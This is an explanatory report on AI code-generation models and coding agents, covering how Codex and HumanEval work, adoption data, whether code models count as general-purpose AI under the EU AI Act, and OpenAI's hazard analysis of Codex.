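# Code-generation models as general-purpose AI: the risks and regulation of programming assistants

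## What AI programming assistants are and how they work

AI programming assistants are software products that write and edit program code at a user's request. Each runs on a code model, which is a language model (an AI system that produces text) trained wholly or substantially to write and edit code. GitHub Copilot, which brought these products to a wide public in 2021, worked as autocomplete, proposing the rest of a line or function that a programmer had begun. The assistants of late 2026 can take a written request, search a company's software, change it, test the change and submit the result for review while the programmer does something else. Some also operate a computer's desktop and draft spreadsheets and contracts. This range of uses is relevant to their legal status because EU law puts special duties on "general-purpose" models, roughly those that competently perform a wide range of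 distinct tasks. The newer abilities also matter for safety, because a programmer can ignore a bad autocomplete suggestion, but an assistant working unsupervised may have acted on its mistake before anyone checks.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or, in code, runs of spaces. It then estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After `for i in range(`, a good model assigns high probability to `len` or `10` and almost none to an unrelated word such as `banana`.

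The model is trained on existing text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). To generate new text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one.

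This procedure does not check whether code works. A model learns to write working programs because they make up much of its training text, and it learns the patterns found in faulty programs in the same way.

GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, could already write simple Python programs from a description, although OpenAI had not trained it for that purpose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how much deliberate training could improve this ability. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and discarded files that looked machine-generated or malformed, which left 159 gigabytes. To create Codex, they took models of the GPT-3 family with up to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the full GPT-3 has, and trained them further on 100 billion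 tokens of this code. This second round of training, with the same objective but narrower text, is called fine-tuning.

Codex's developers were surprised to find that starting from a model pretrained on English text gave no better final result than training from scratch, possibly because the code dataset was so large. Starting from the pretrained model only made training converge faster. The usual description of Codex as GPT-3 plus code therefore probably overstates GPT-3's contribution.

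### HumanEval and pass@k

Researchers had mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. This is a poor guide because two programs can look alike and behave differently, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from Codex often scored higher on resemblance than right ones. They instead graded programs by behaviour, using a test called HumanEval. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because the model had trained on much of GitHub, which is full of solutions to published puzzles. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A program then runs the function through unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, which compare its output with the right answer. A sample counts as correct only if it passes them all.

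The problems vary widely in difficulty. A single attempt by the largest Codex model passed about 90% of the time when the task was to add one to every number in a list. The pass rate was 17% for summing the odd numbers in even positions (counting from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12) and 0.5% for undoing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

Because the model draws its tokens at random, the same problem yields a different program on each try. The standard score is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the tests. To estimate it, a tester generates n samples for a problem, counts the c correct ones and computes

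**pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices that contain nothing but failures. Take n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct. For k = 1, seven of the ten choices fail, and the score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, 21 of them made up of two failures, which gives 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. At k = 8 the score reaches 1, since there are only seven failures to choose from. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51 for the pair, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

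In 2021, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of test problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. With one attempt, GPT-3 solved 0%, and GPT-J, an openly available model whose training text included some code, solved 11.4%. A version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

The scores for 100 samples overstate what a programmer using autocomplete would get. HumanEval uses tests to pick out a correct program from the hundred, but the programmer has no such tests and wants to see one suggestion. When the team instead chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average token probability, the improved version solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% with test-based selection.

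These numbers are all out of date. Leading models now solve nearly all of HumanEval, so it no longer distinguishes between them, and newer tests use larger tasks. The best known, SWE-bench, uses issues from real repositories, where a fix has to fit code that other people wrote. Other research tracks agents' work in real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base, submitted for review) that five commercial agents and human programmers opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days of accepting them, projects had undone 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's agent and 14.5% of those from a rival, Devin. People may give agents the easier jobs, so these rates do not compare agents and programmers on equal work. They do show that "AI-written code" is too coarse a category, since the two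 agents differed more from each other than either did from the human programmers.

### Model, assistant and agent

Models, assistants and coding agents are easily confused. A model only turns text into probabilities for the next token, so it cannot open a file by itself. An assistant is the product built around a model, with software that gathers text to send to the model, displays the output and charges for the service. Different companies can own the model and the assistant. In 2021, for example, GitHub offered an assistant that used a model made by OpenAI. A coding agent is an assistant that reads files, runs commands and changes software over many steps with little supervision.

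*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" in pursuit of a goal. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as tools for searching files, editing them or running commands. The model is trained to write tool requests in a fixed format. The harness checks each reply for a request, carries out any it finds, perhaps after asking the user's permission, and sends the result back to the model with all the earlier text. The loop ends when a reply signals that the task is complete.

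A small case shows the loop at work. A shop's reporting software contains this function:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

It crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. A developer asks the agent to fix the crash and make sure the tests pass.

The model's first reply is a request to search for `average`. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text: the function is in one file, and a second file uses it to print monthly sales. The next reply contains a short plan and a request to read both files. The reply after that contains an edit that makes the function return 0 for an empty list and a request to run the tests. One test fails because the report should print a dash for a month without sales and now prints 0. The harness adds the error message to the text, and the model then produces a different edit that returns Python's "no value"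 marker, which the second file already prints as a dash. The tests pass. The model's last reply is a summary with no tool request, so the harness stops.

At every step the model only predicted tokens. Models have improved greatly since 2021, but the other change is that the loop feeds the consequences of each attempt back into the next prediction. This also gives the model a way to tell a working attempt from a broken one, which autocomplete lacked, at least where the project has good tests. The drawback is that the text in the loop often grows to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Robbes and colleagues note. Developers tend to leave the agent running in the background and check on it between other jobs.

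### From Copilot to the agents of 2026

A production version of Codex powered the first Copilot. The paper that introduced Codex discussed the hazards of releasing such a model, including insecure code and economic effects. For the next few years, most assistants completed lines and blocks of code or answered questions in a chat window. Agents became a distinct kind of product in the first half of 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code among the early leaders.

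OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own agent. The new Codex began in April 2025 as a command-line tool with few users, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). OpenAI added a desktop application for managing several agents at once in February 2026, and in April it gave Codex the ability to operate a computer's other programs. By June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth of them were office workers rather than developers, and used it to make reports, presentations and contracts. 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) reports that the desktop application became the desktop version of ChatGPT in July, and that Codex and its office counterpart together had more than 40 million weekly users by October. At its developer conference in September,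 OpenAI moved Codex tasks to the cloud, where they continue after the user shuts the laptop, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

"Codex" has therefore meant both a model that completed Python functions and, later, an agent that runs on newer, far stronger models. A study's date usually shows which one it covers. The 28.8% result on HumanEval is for the 2021 model, while the figure of 6.1% of changes undone is for the agent.

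### How widely programmers use them

Most programmers who answer surveys use AI tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polls its readers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents, and 73% of those with an assistant or agent used it daily. They mostly generated code in areas they knew (67%) or looked for bugs (61%). Only 20% used AI to deploy or run live systems. A smaller poll, in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that the share using agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

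These respondents are volunteers, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide and that the main question changed in 2026. Mascellino's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 97% of 831 software professionals, from a survey for the security vendor Black Duck.

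Researchers can check self-reported use against traces in the code. Many agents sign their changes as co-authors, and projects often store instruction files for them. Robbes and colleagues searched about 128,000 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22–29% had adopted agents by February 2026 and 32–38% by the end of May. The same team's earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15–19% for October 2025. Adoption is higher in new projects. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces in 72–76% of projects started after August 2025. In 41% of the new projects, they could attribute more than a fifth of all changes to AI.

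Users can switch the marks off, so counts based on them run low. This probably explains part of the large gap between two estimates of the share of pull requests that come from agents. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports GitHub data in which agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks visible agent activity, found a mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. Some important software has hardly changed on this measure. The analyst firm RedMonk examined 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and could prove machine authorship for less than 1% of the code, which it calls a lower bound.

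### How much code AI writes

The highest reported shares of AI-written code come from AI developers' accounts of their own work. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its newly merged production code (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). Google's figure for new code was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares that with a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code in early 2026, according to *AI-generated merged code holds steady* by DX, a company that measures engineering teams.

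Those last two figures rest on programmers' guesses about their own work. The *Science* paper *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) instead uses a trained classifier to detect AI-written Python functions. From more than 30 million contributions by some 160,000 developers, it estimates that about a third of new functions in the United States were written with AI support by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. This method is the most reliable of those cited here, but its data are the oldest and predate the widespread use of agents. No comparable measurement covers the whole industry in 2026, and the percentage of AI-written code may be growing less useful as a measure. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that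 the percentage was no longer relevant inside the company, which now tracks productivity and quality instead.

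## When a code-writing model counts as general-purpose

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must document it and publish a summary of its training data. These duties don't apply to narrow models. Code models are hard to classify because writing code looks like a single skill but is used in banking, medicine and video games, and some of the models that write code also draft contracts. Their classification depends on what "general" means, and researchers and lawmakers have used the word in several senses.

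### Generality and capability

A system can be general in four ways. It may have many abilities, which are broad kinds of processing such as vision, language or reasoning. It may serve many domains, which are sectors such as health or education. It may perform many tasks, each with a specific goal, such as summarising a report or labelling data. Or it may produce many kinds of output, from essays to moves in a game. A system can be general in one of these ways but not the others. An image classifier has one ability and one task, but it is general by domain because a hospital and a factory can both use it. A model that only writes Python functions is also general only by domain, since it produces nothing but code, which every sector uses.

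Generality also differs from capability, which is how well a system does something. Generality is how widely and evenly that competence is spread across tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was highly capable but narrow, while a model that does a hundred things in a mediocre way is general. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats *frontier* AI, the usual name for models at or near the state of the art, as a subset of general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model need not be at the frontier, and a code model could top every programming benchmark and still be narrow.

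Generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a two-level scheme, "narrow" and "general", with a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The top level is a system that can do every human cognitive task. Regulators have to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, so they must set a threshold somewhere on the scale.

In an influential 2022 proposal, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and co-authors defined a general-purpose system as one that can do several different tasks, or can be adapted to do them. At least some must be tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for. Under this definition, GPT-3's ability to write simple programs is evidence of generality, because nobody had trained it to do so. Codex programmed far better, but oddly its programming does not meet the second condition, because OpenAI had trained it specifically to program. To qualify, Codex would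 also have to perform tasks it was not trained for.

### Four tests, applied to a code model

Every definition of this kind depends on what makes two tasks distinct. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compares four ways to decide whether a system does enough distinct tasks: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

The quantity test counts how many tasks on a list a model can do and compares the count with a threshold. Possible lists include the US occupational database O*NET, which has about 19,500 task statements and a coarser set of 300 work activities, and BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tasks for testing language models. A code model's score depends almost entirely on how finely the list divides programming. Completing a function, translating it into another programming language, writing tests for it, finding its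 bugs and explaining it in English could count as five tasks or one. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers may exploit a numerical threshold to avoid scrutiny, and a code-model developer would prefer a list that counts these as one.

Under the performance test, a task counts only if the system does it well. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a rudimentary autocomplete, which could in theory write the rest of a complex report but would do it badly. The test excludes many tasks that a system can do only in theory, but it requires a pass mark, and there is no agreed one. Regulators might disagree, for example, about whether Codex's score of 28.8% on HumanEval is competent.

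Adaptability is the ease with which a system takes on new tasks, whether from a few examples in the prompt or through further training. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, is one example. The game's makers had customised the model for one purpose, but players found prompts that gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities. There is some evidence that Codex can adapt to new tasks that still involve code. Chen and colleagues found it simple to train a model for the reverse job of describing in English what a piece of code does.

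The emergence test checks for abilities that appear as developers increase a model's size, data or computing power. It is the least useful of the four tests here. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear, and Uuk and colleagues accept that a lack of emergent abilities should not disqualify a system. Codex's scores on HumanEval rose smoothly with size, from 13.2% at 300 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion.

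For code models, adaptability and performance together are the most informative criteria, because they cover what the model can do outside programming and how well. That matters more than how someone has divided programming into separate tasks.

### How the EU wording changed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which suits a CV-screening program much better than a system without a fixed purpose. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the body of member-state governments), added a definition of general-purpose AI. It covered systems able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images and speech, answering questions and translating. In 2022 France, then in the chair, added that such systems may be used in "a plurality of contexts" and built into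 many other systems.

The Council's text of December 2022 kept the list and applied it to systems "intended by the provider" to perform such functions. This was too broad in one respect, because a program that only translated would qualify. Uuk and colleagues thought the wording might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups believed their systems were general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. The reliance on the provider's intention was a different weakness for code models, because a company could have argued that it intended its model only for programming.

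In May 2023 the European Parliament adopted a definition close to the one Gutierrez and co-authors had proposed, and it reached agreement with the Council that December. Article 3(63) of the resulting Act defines a general-purpose AI *model*. The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider brings it to market, and developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of downstream systems. The article describes training on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled text, as in next-token prediction) as typical but not required. It exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

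The final text drops both the list of functions and the provider's intention, so a company cannot take a broad model out of the category by selling it as a programming tool. The word "competently" adds the performance test. The text also omits the condition about untrained tasks, so a developer could in principle make a model general by training it for each of many tasks. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but left this definition unchanged.

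### The 10^23 FLOP test

"Significant generality" is hard for a small company to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

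Code counts as language under this test. Language can be text or audio, and the Commission states in footnote 2, without giving an argument, that it understands text to include code. It singles out language on the grounds that models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. That reasoning fits a model that reads and writes English alongside Python, but it is less convincing for one that can only continue a line of code.

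The European Commission calls the test "not an absolute rule" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the test is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails it is general-purpose if it has both qualities. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text and uses ten times the threshold amount of computing. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

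To estimate training compute for an ordinary language model, the guidelines give the approximation

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

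Training a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under half the threshold. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than double the threshold. A 30% error in either estimate would not move the model across the threshold. The table compares both with three unnamed language models from the Commission's annex.

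| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small code model | 1.5 billion | 5 trillion | 4.5 × 10^22 | No |
| Larger code model | 7 billion | 5.5 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| Commission's model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's model D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |

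Model D is almost the same size as the small code model but falls on the other side of the Commission's compute threshold, because its developer trained it on more than three times as much text. Model A has six times as many parameters as model C but used less training compute. Model A fails the Commission's test even though it fits the description in the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and large training datasets as general.

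The consultation draft proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explains that it raised the figure tenfold because the smaller models it had used as references came from academic and non-profit groups, which it considered unrepresentative. The increase moved the small code model in the table from well above the threshold to below it, although what such a model can do had not changed. The Commission itself calls the number "an imperfect proxy".

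### Where the 2021 Codex falls

The 2021 Codex is a useful test case, although it predates the Act. Chen and colleagues report that training the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took "hundreds of petaflop/s-days" and that fine-tuning it into Codex took a similar amount. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

"Hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 900. If each stage took 200 petaflop/s-days, the total would be 400, or 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and if each took 900, it would be 1,800, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Codex would cross the threshold at about 580 petaflop/s-days per stage, which is within this range.

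Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on 100 billion tokens, which by the formula took 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 83 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3 models on about 300 billion tokens, which adds 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 250 petaflop/s-days. The paper's "hundreds" fits the figure for the original training but not the one for fine-tuning, and the paper does not explain the difference. The formula gives a total of about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP for Codex. If fine-tuning used as much compute as the original training, the total is about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

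Codex was probably below 10^23 by a factor of two to three, though its developers' wording is loose enough that the figure could be higher. All of these estimates are above the draft threshold of 10^22. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose by exception, so the arithmetic only determines which side has to justify its position.

### Is a model general because programs are?

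There is a tempting shortcut past all this measurement:

1. A good code model can write a working program for almost any purpose a user can describe.
2. Programs can do almost anything that involves processing information, such as keeping accounts, forecasting the weather or playing chess.
3. Whatever a program can do, the model that wrote it can do.
4. So a good code model can do almost anything, and is general.

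Premise 3 is the weak step. A model that writes a chess program has done one task, writing a program, and may itself play chess badly. On this view, programming is one skill used in many domains, just as transcription is used in hospitals, courts and newsrooms but remains a narrow task in the Commission's example. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) adds a good reason not to count uses. If having many uses made software general, encryption and the small routines that convert data into a standard text format would be among the most general-purpose software. The paper proposes counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do.

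This reply holds for a model that turns precise specifications into code, but it is weaker when the request is vague. Someone who asks for "a program that prepares my company's VAT return" needs a model that can interpret English, apply the tax rules and predict which awkward cases will come up. Much of that work is not programming, so a model that does it well has shown competence outside programming.

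The reply is also weaker once the model can run what it writes. Suppose a manager asks an agent for last quarter's unpaid invoices. The agent writes a ten-line script, runs it and returns a list. The manager may never learn that a program was involved. For jobs like this, premise 3 is close to true, because the system that writes the program also carries out the task. But the system must still do so competently across a wide range of jobs, and that ability is only assumed in premise 1.

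### Hard cases

If a company takes a broad language model and offers it only for code completion, the model remains general-purpose under Article 3(63), because the restriction lies in the product, not the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) goes further and, for its own analysis, treats a general-purpose model as still general after fine-tuning for a single prediction task. That may go too far as a legal rule, since heavy fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities and the Act's definition depends on what the model can do.

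A model trained from scratch on code alone, and able only to continue it, is narrow by every measure if its training used less than 10^23 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP it would meet the Commission's indicative test, because code counts as text. Its provider would then have to invoke the exception by analogy with transcription models, since none of the examples that accompany the test is a code model. Such a model is realistic, given that Codex's developers got equally good results on code whether or not they started from GPT-3. A programming benchmark therefore cannot settle whether a model is general, because two models could have the same coding score while only one could discuss history.

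A code model that answers questions on other subjects counts as general-purpose only if it answers them well. Chen and colleagues found that prompts could make Codex write racist and denigrating remarks in code comments. This shows that Codex could still produce English prose of a sort, but hardly that it was competent at a range of tasks.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic test in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They would measure models in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave open the pass mark and the way to combine the scores, and those choices could decide the result for a model that is much stronger in some areas than in others. With a pass mark of 0.6, a hypothetical code model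 that scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 would pass on its ordinary average of 0.65 but fail on its harmonic mean of 0.53, which penalises low scores more heavily. The harmonic mean seems closer to the idea of generality as evenly spread competence, although the Act prescribes neither.

**A current agent doing office work** is the easiest of the three cases to classify. Office workers already use OpenAI's Codex agent for reports, presentations and contracts. This work varies by domain, task and output, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "performing actions on a computer" as an example of what general-purpose AI does. Such use is better evidence of demand than of competence, but it is hard to see how a model that handles all this work could be called narrow.

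A model can also meet the compute test for a small fraction of what a leading system costs. One of the Commission's reference models reached 10^23 FLOP with 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time, which would cost about $400,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

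Strictly, though, Article 3(63) classifies the model, and the agent is a system built on it. The difference matters because much office work requires file access and the ability to run programs, which the harness supplies. Burden and colleagues argue that assessors should consider such components when judging a model's generality. On that approach, a code model could become general-purpose without further training, once someone gives it the right tools.

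## The hazard analysis OpenAI made for Codex

Classifying a model as general-purpose determines its provider's legal duties, but doesn't show what harm the model could do. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI examined the harm Codex could do using hazard analysis, a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems. The paper that introduced Codex gave a short account of the hazards. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., 2022) then described the method and included part of the resulting table.

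### Hazards, mishaps and risk

Khlaaf and colleagues adapted the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to an unplanned harmful event, called a mishap. For example, a frayed lift cable is a hazard because it could lead to a mishap, the fall of the lift. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. By this definition, an insecure line of code is a hazard as soon as a company installs it, even if no attacker ever finds it.

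Under the standard, engineers list a system's hazards, rate the risk of each, choose measures to reduce it and check that the measures work. A designated authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense ranks the measures by effectiveness. The most effective is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features and warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone.

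Rating a hazard requires some knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails. The maker of a pressure valve has that knowledge, but OpenAI lacked it for Codex. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore tested the model's abilities first and used the results to estimate how likely each hazard was, an order they concede may seem counter-intuitive.

### What Codex could and could not write

Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to grade the difficulty of the request given to the model. Common measures of code complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a program, describe the finished program. A request is harder if it states only a broad intention, because the model must work out the design itself, or if the program has to keep track of many things that affect one another.

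Codex did fairly well with two or three related variables and usually failed with four or more. The paper that introduced Codex contains a small example. The request was to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of the four numbers. Codex wrote:

```python
def do_work(x, y, z, w):
    t = y + 3
    u = x - 4
    v = z * w
    return v
```

The function never subtracts 4 from `w`, and it returns the product of only two numbers. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the correct answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the function returns 12.

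Codex failed at every level of difficulty on tasks involving concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at the same time. Such programs need safeguards so that, for example, two simultaneous withdrawals cannot both spend the same bank balance. Codex also struggled with solutions that spanned several modules, and it could not handle system-level requests, such as the requirements for an aircraft, or write the building blocks of advanced cryptography. It was much more useful for machine learning, where it produced standard code for loading data and setting up models. That code was not always correct, but a user could easily fix it.

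Khlaaf and colleagues give no pass rates for these tests, and an expert had to interpret the outputs. They also found that changing one word of a request often changed whether the answer was correct. The earlier Codex paper measured a related weakness more precisely, using requests that chained simple operations on text. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, so four extra operations would reduce it to between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of its original value.

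### From hazard to rating

Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards in six areas:

- the applications people build with the model
- alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what users intend
- system design, including the interface and documentation
- regulation and law
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

The military standard covers injury, damage to equipment and the environment, and financial loss. A language model can also do harm through what it writes, so the team defined four kinds of loss. *Direct harm* includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property and the denial of important services. *Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation* is output that drives someone to harm themselves or others, or to join in extremism. *Discriminatory harm* perpetuates systemic harm against a group. *Consequential error* covers bad judgements that reduce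 people's quality of life, such as when false information causes someone to lose access to a service.

The team then assigned each hazard a severity from 1 to 4. Category 1, catastrophic, includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, critical, includes injuries that put several people in hospital and consequential errors that affect many people. Category 3, major, covers injuries or errors that affect a few people, and category 4, minor, covers injuries or errors without long-term harm. The definitions overlap because category 1 also lists "direct harm", which includes psychological injury. An abusive message that upsets someone for an hour could therefore count as either catastrophic or minor.

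A letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable) gives the probability. The number and letter together form the hazard risk index, which determines what management must do:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
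| 3: major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| 4: minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means the risk is unacceptable and the company must halt operations and fix the problem immediately. "Senior decision" means the risk is undesirable and upper management must accept or reject it. "Review" means the risk is acceptable after management review, and "accept" means it is acceptable without review. This rule is stricter than the Department of Defense's matrix for combinations 2D, 3A and 3C.

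The letter, which rates likelihood, is the less reliable half of the index. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that likelihood is the hardest part of a risk matrix to assess, because historical data describe past systems and new ones differ from them. (STPA is a method for finding how complex systems become unsafe.) Codex was new and had almost no such data. The military standard generally reserves "improbable" for probabilities below one in a million, and a set of test prompts graded by experts cannot establish a probability that low.

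Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing controls that make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle they trace to Britain's workplace safety law of 1974. Under this principle, a company should weigh the safety gained from a control against its cost. Some of their proposed controls were available immediately, such as limits on the number of requests, filters on outputs, and pauses that encourage users to read the code. One filter would hold back a suggestion until the user's intention was clear, so the model could complete "fem" as "female" but could not do the same with "f". Others needed research or long-term investment, such as removing from the training data the software libraries that make deepfakes and surveillance cheaper. The team gives no costs and calls the size of each control's effect an open question, so the ratings "after controls" are expert guesses.

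### Two ratings worked through

In the first hazard, a programmer asks Codex for help with code that already contains a bug. Codex adds more defects, including vulnerabilities, and the finished software exposes its users' private data. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B. The harm fits severity category 2, which covers consequential errors that affect many people, and B, meaning "probable", fits a model that tended to imitate the code it was given.

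Under the decision rule, 2B means "stop". However, this rating does not account for controls, so it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI should have withdrawn Codex. The proposed controls were security tools that analyse the code, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. They lowered the rating to 2C, which still requires a decision by senior management. Documentation is among the weakest types of control in the military ranking, so most of the reduction would have to come from the analysis tools and the training.

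The second hazard is that Codex helps a state, a political group or some other malicious actor build weapons or aerospace systems. Its severity is 1, because people could die, and its probability is E, because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues proposed limiting the rate of requests and the generation of helper functions, the small routines that programmers combine into larger programs. These controls changed the rating from 1E to 3E.

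It is hard to see why a rate limit should lower severity. The limit makes a weapons program slower and more expensive to write, which reduces the chance that anyone finishes it, but it doesn't change how many people a finished weapon could kill. The military standard allows controls that reduce severity, and a cap on helper functions might keep the resulting system crude. A more likely explanation is that the scale has no letter below E, so the index could not show a further fall in probability. The change had no practical effect, since 1E and 3E both require only a management review.

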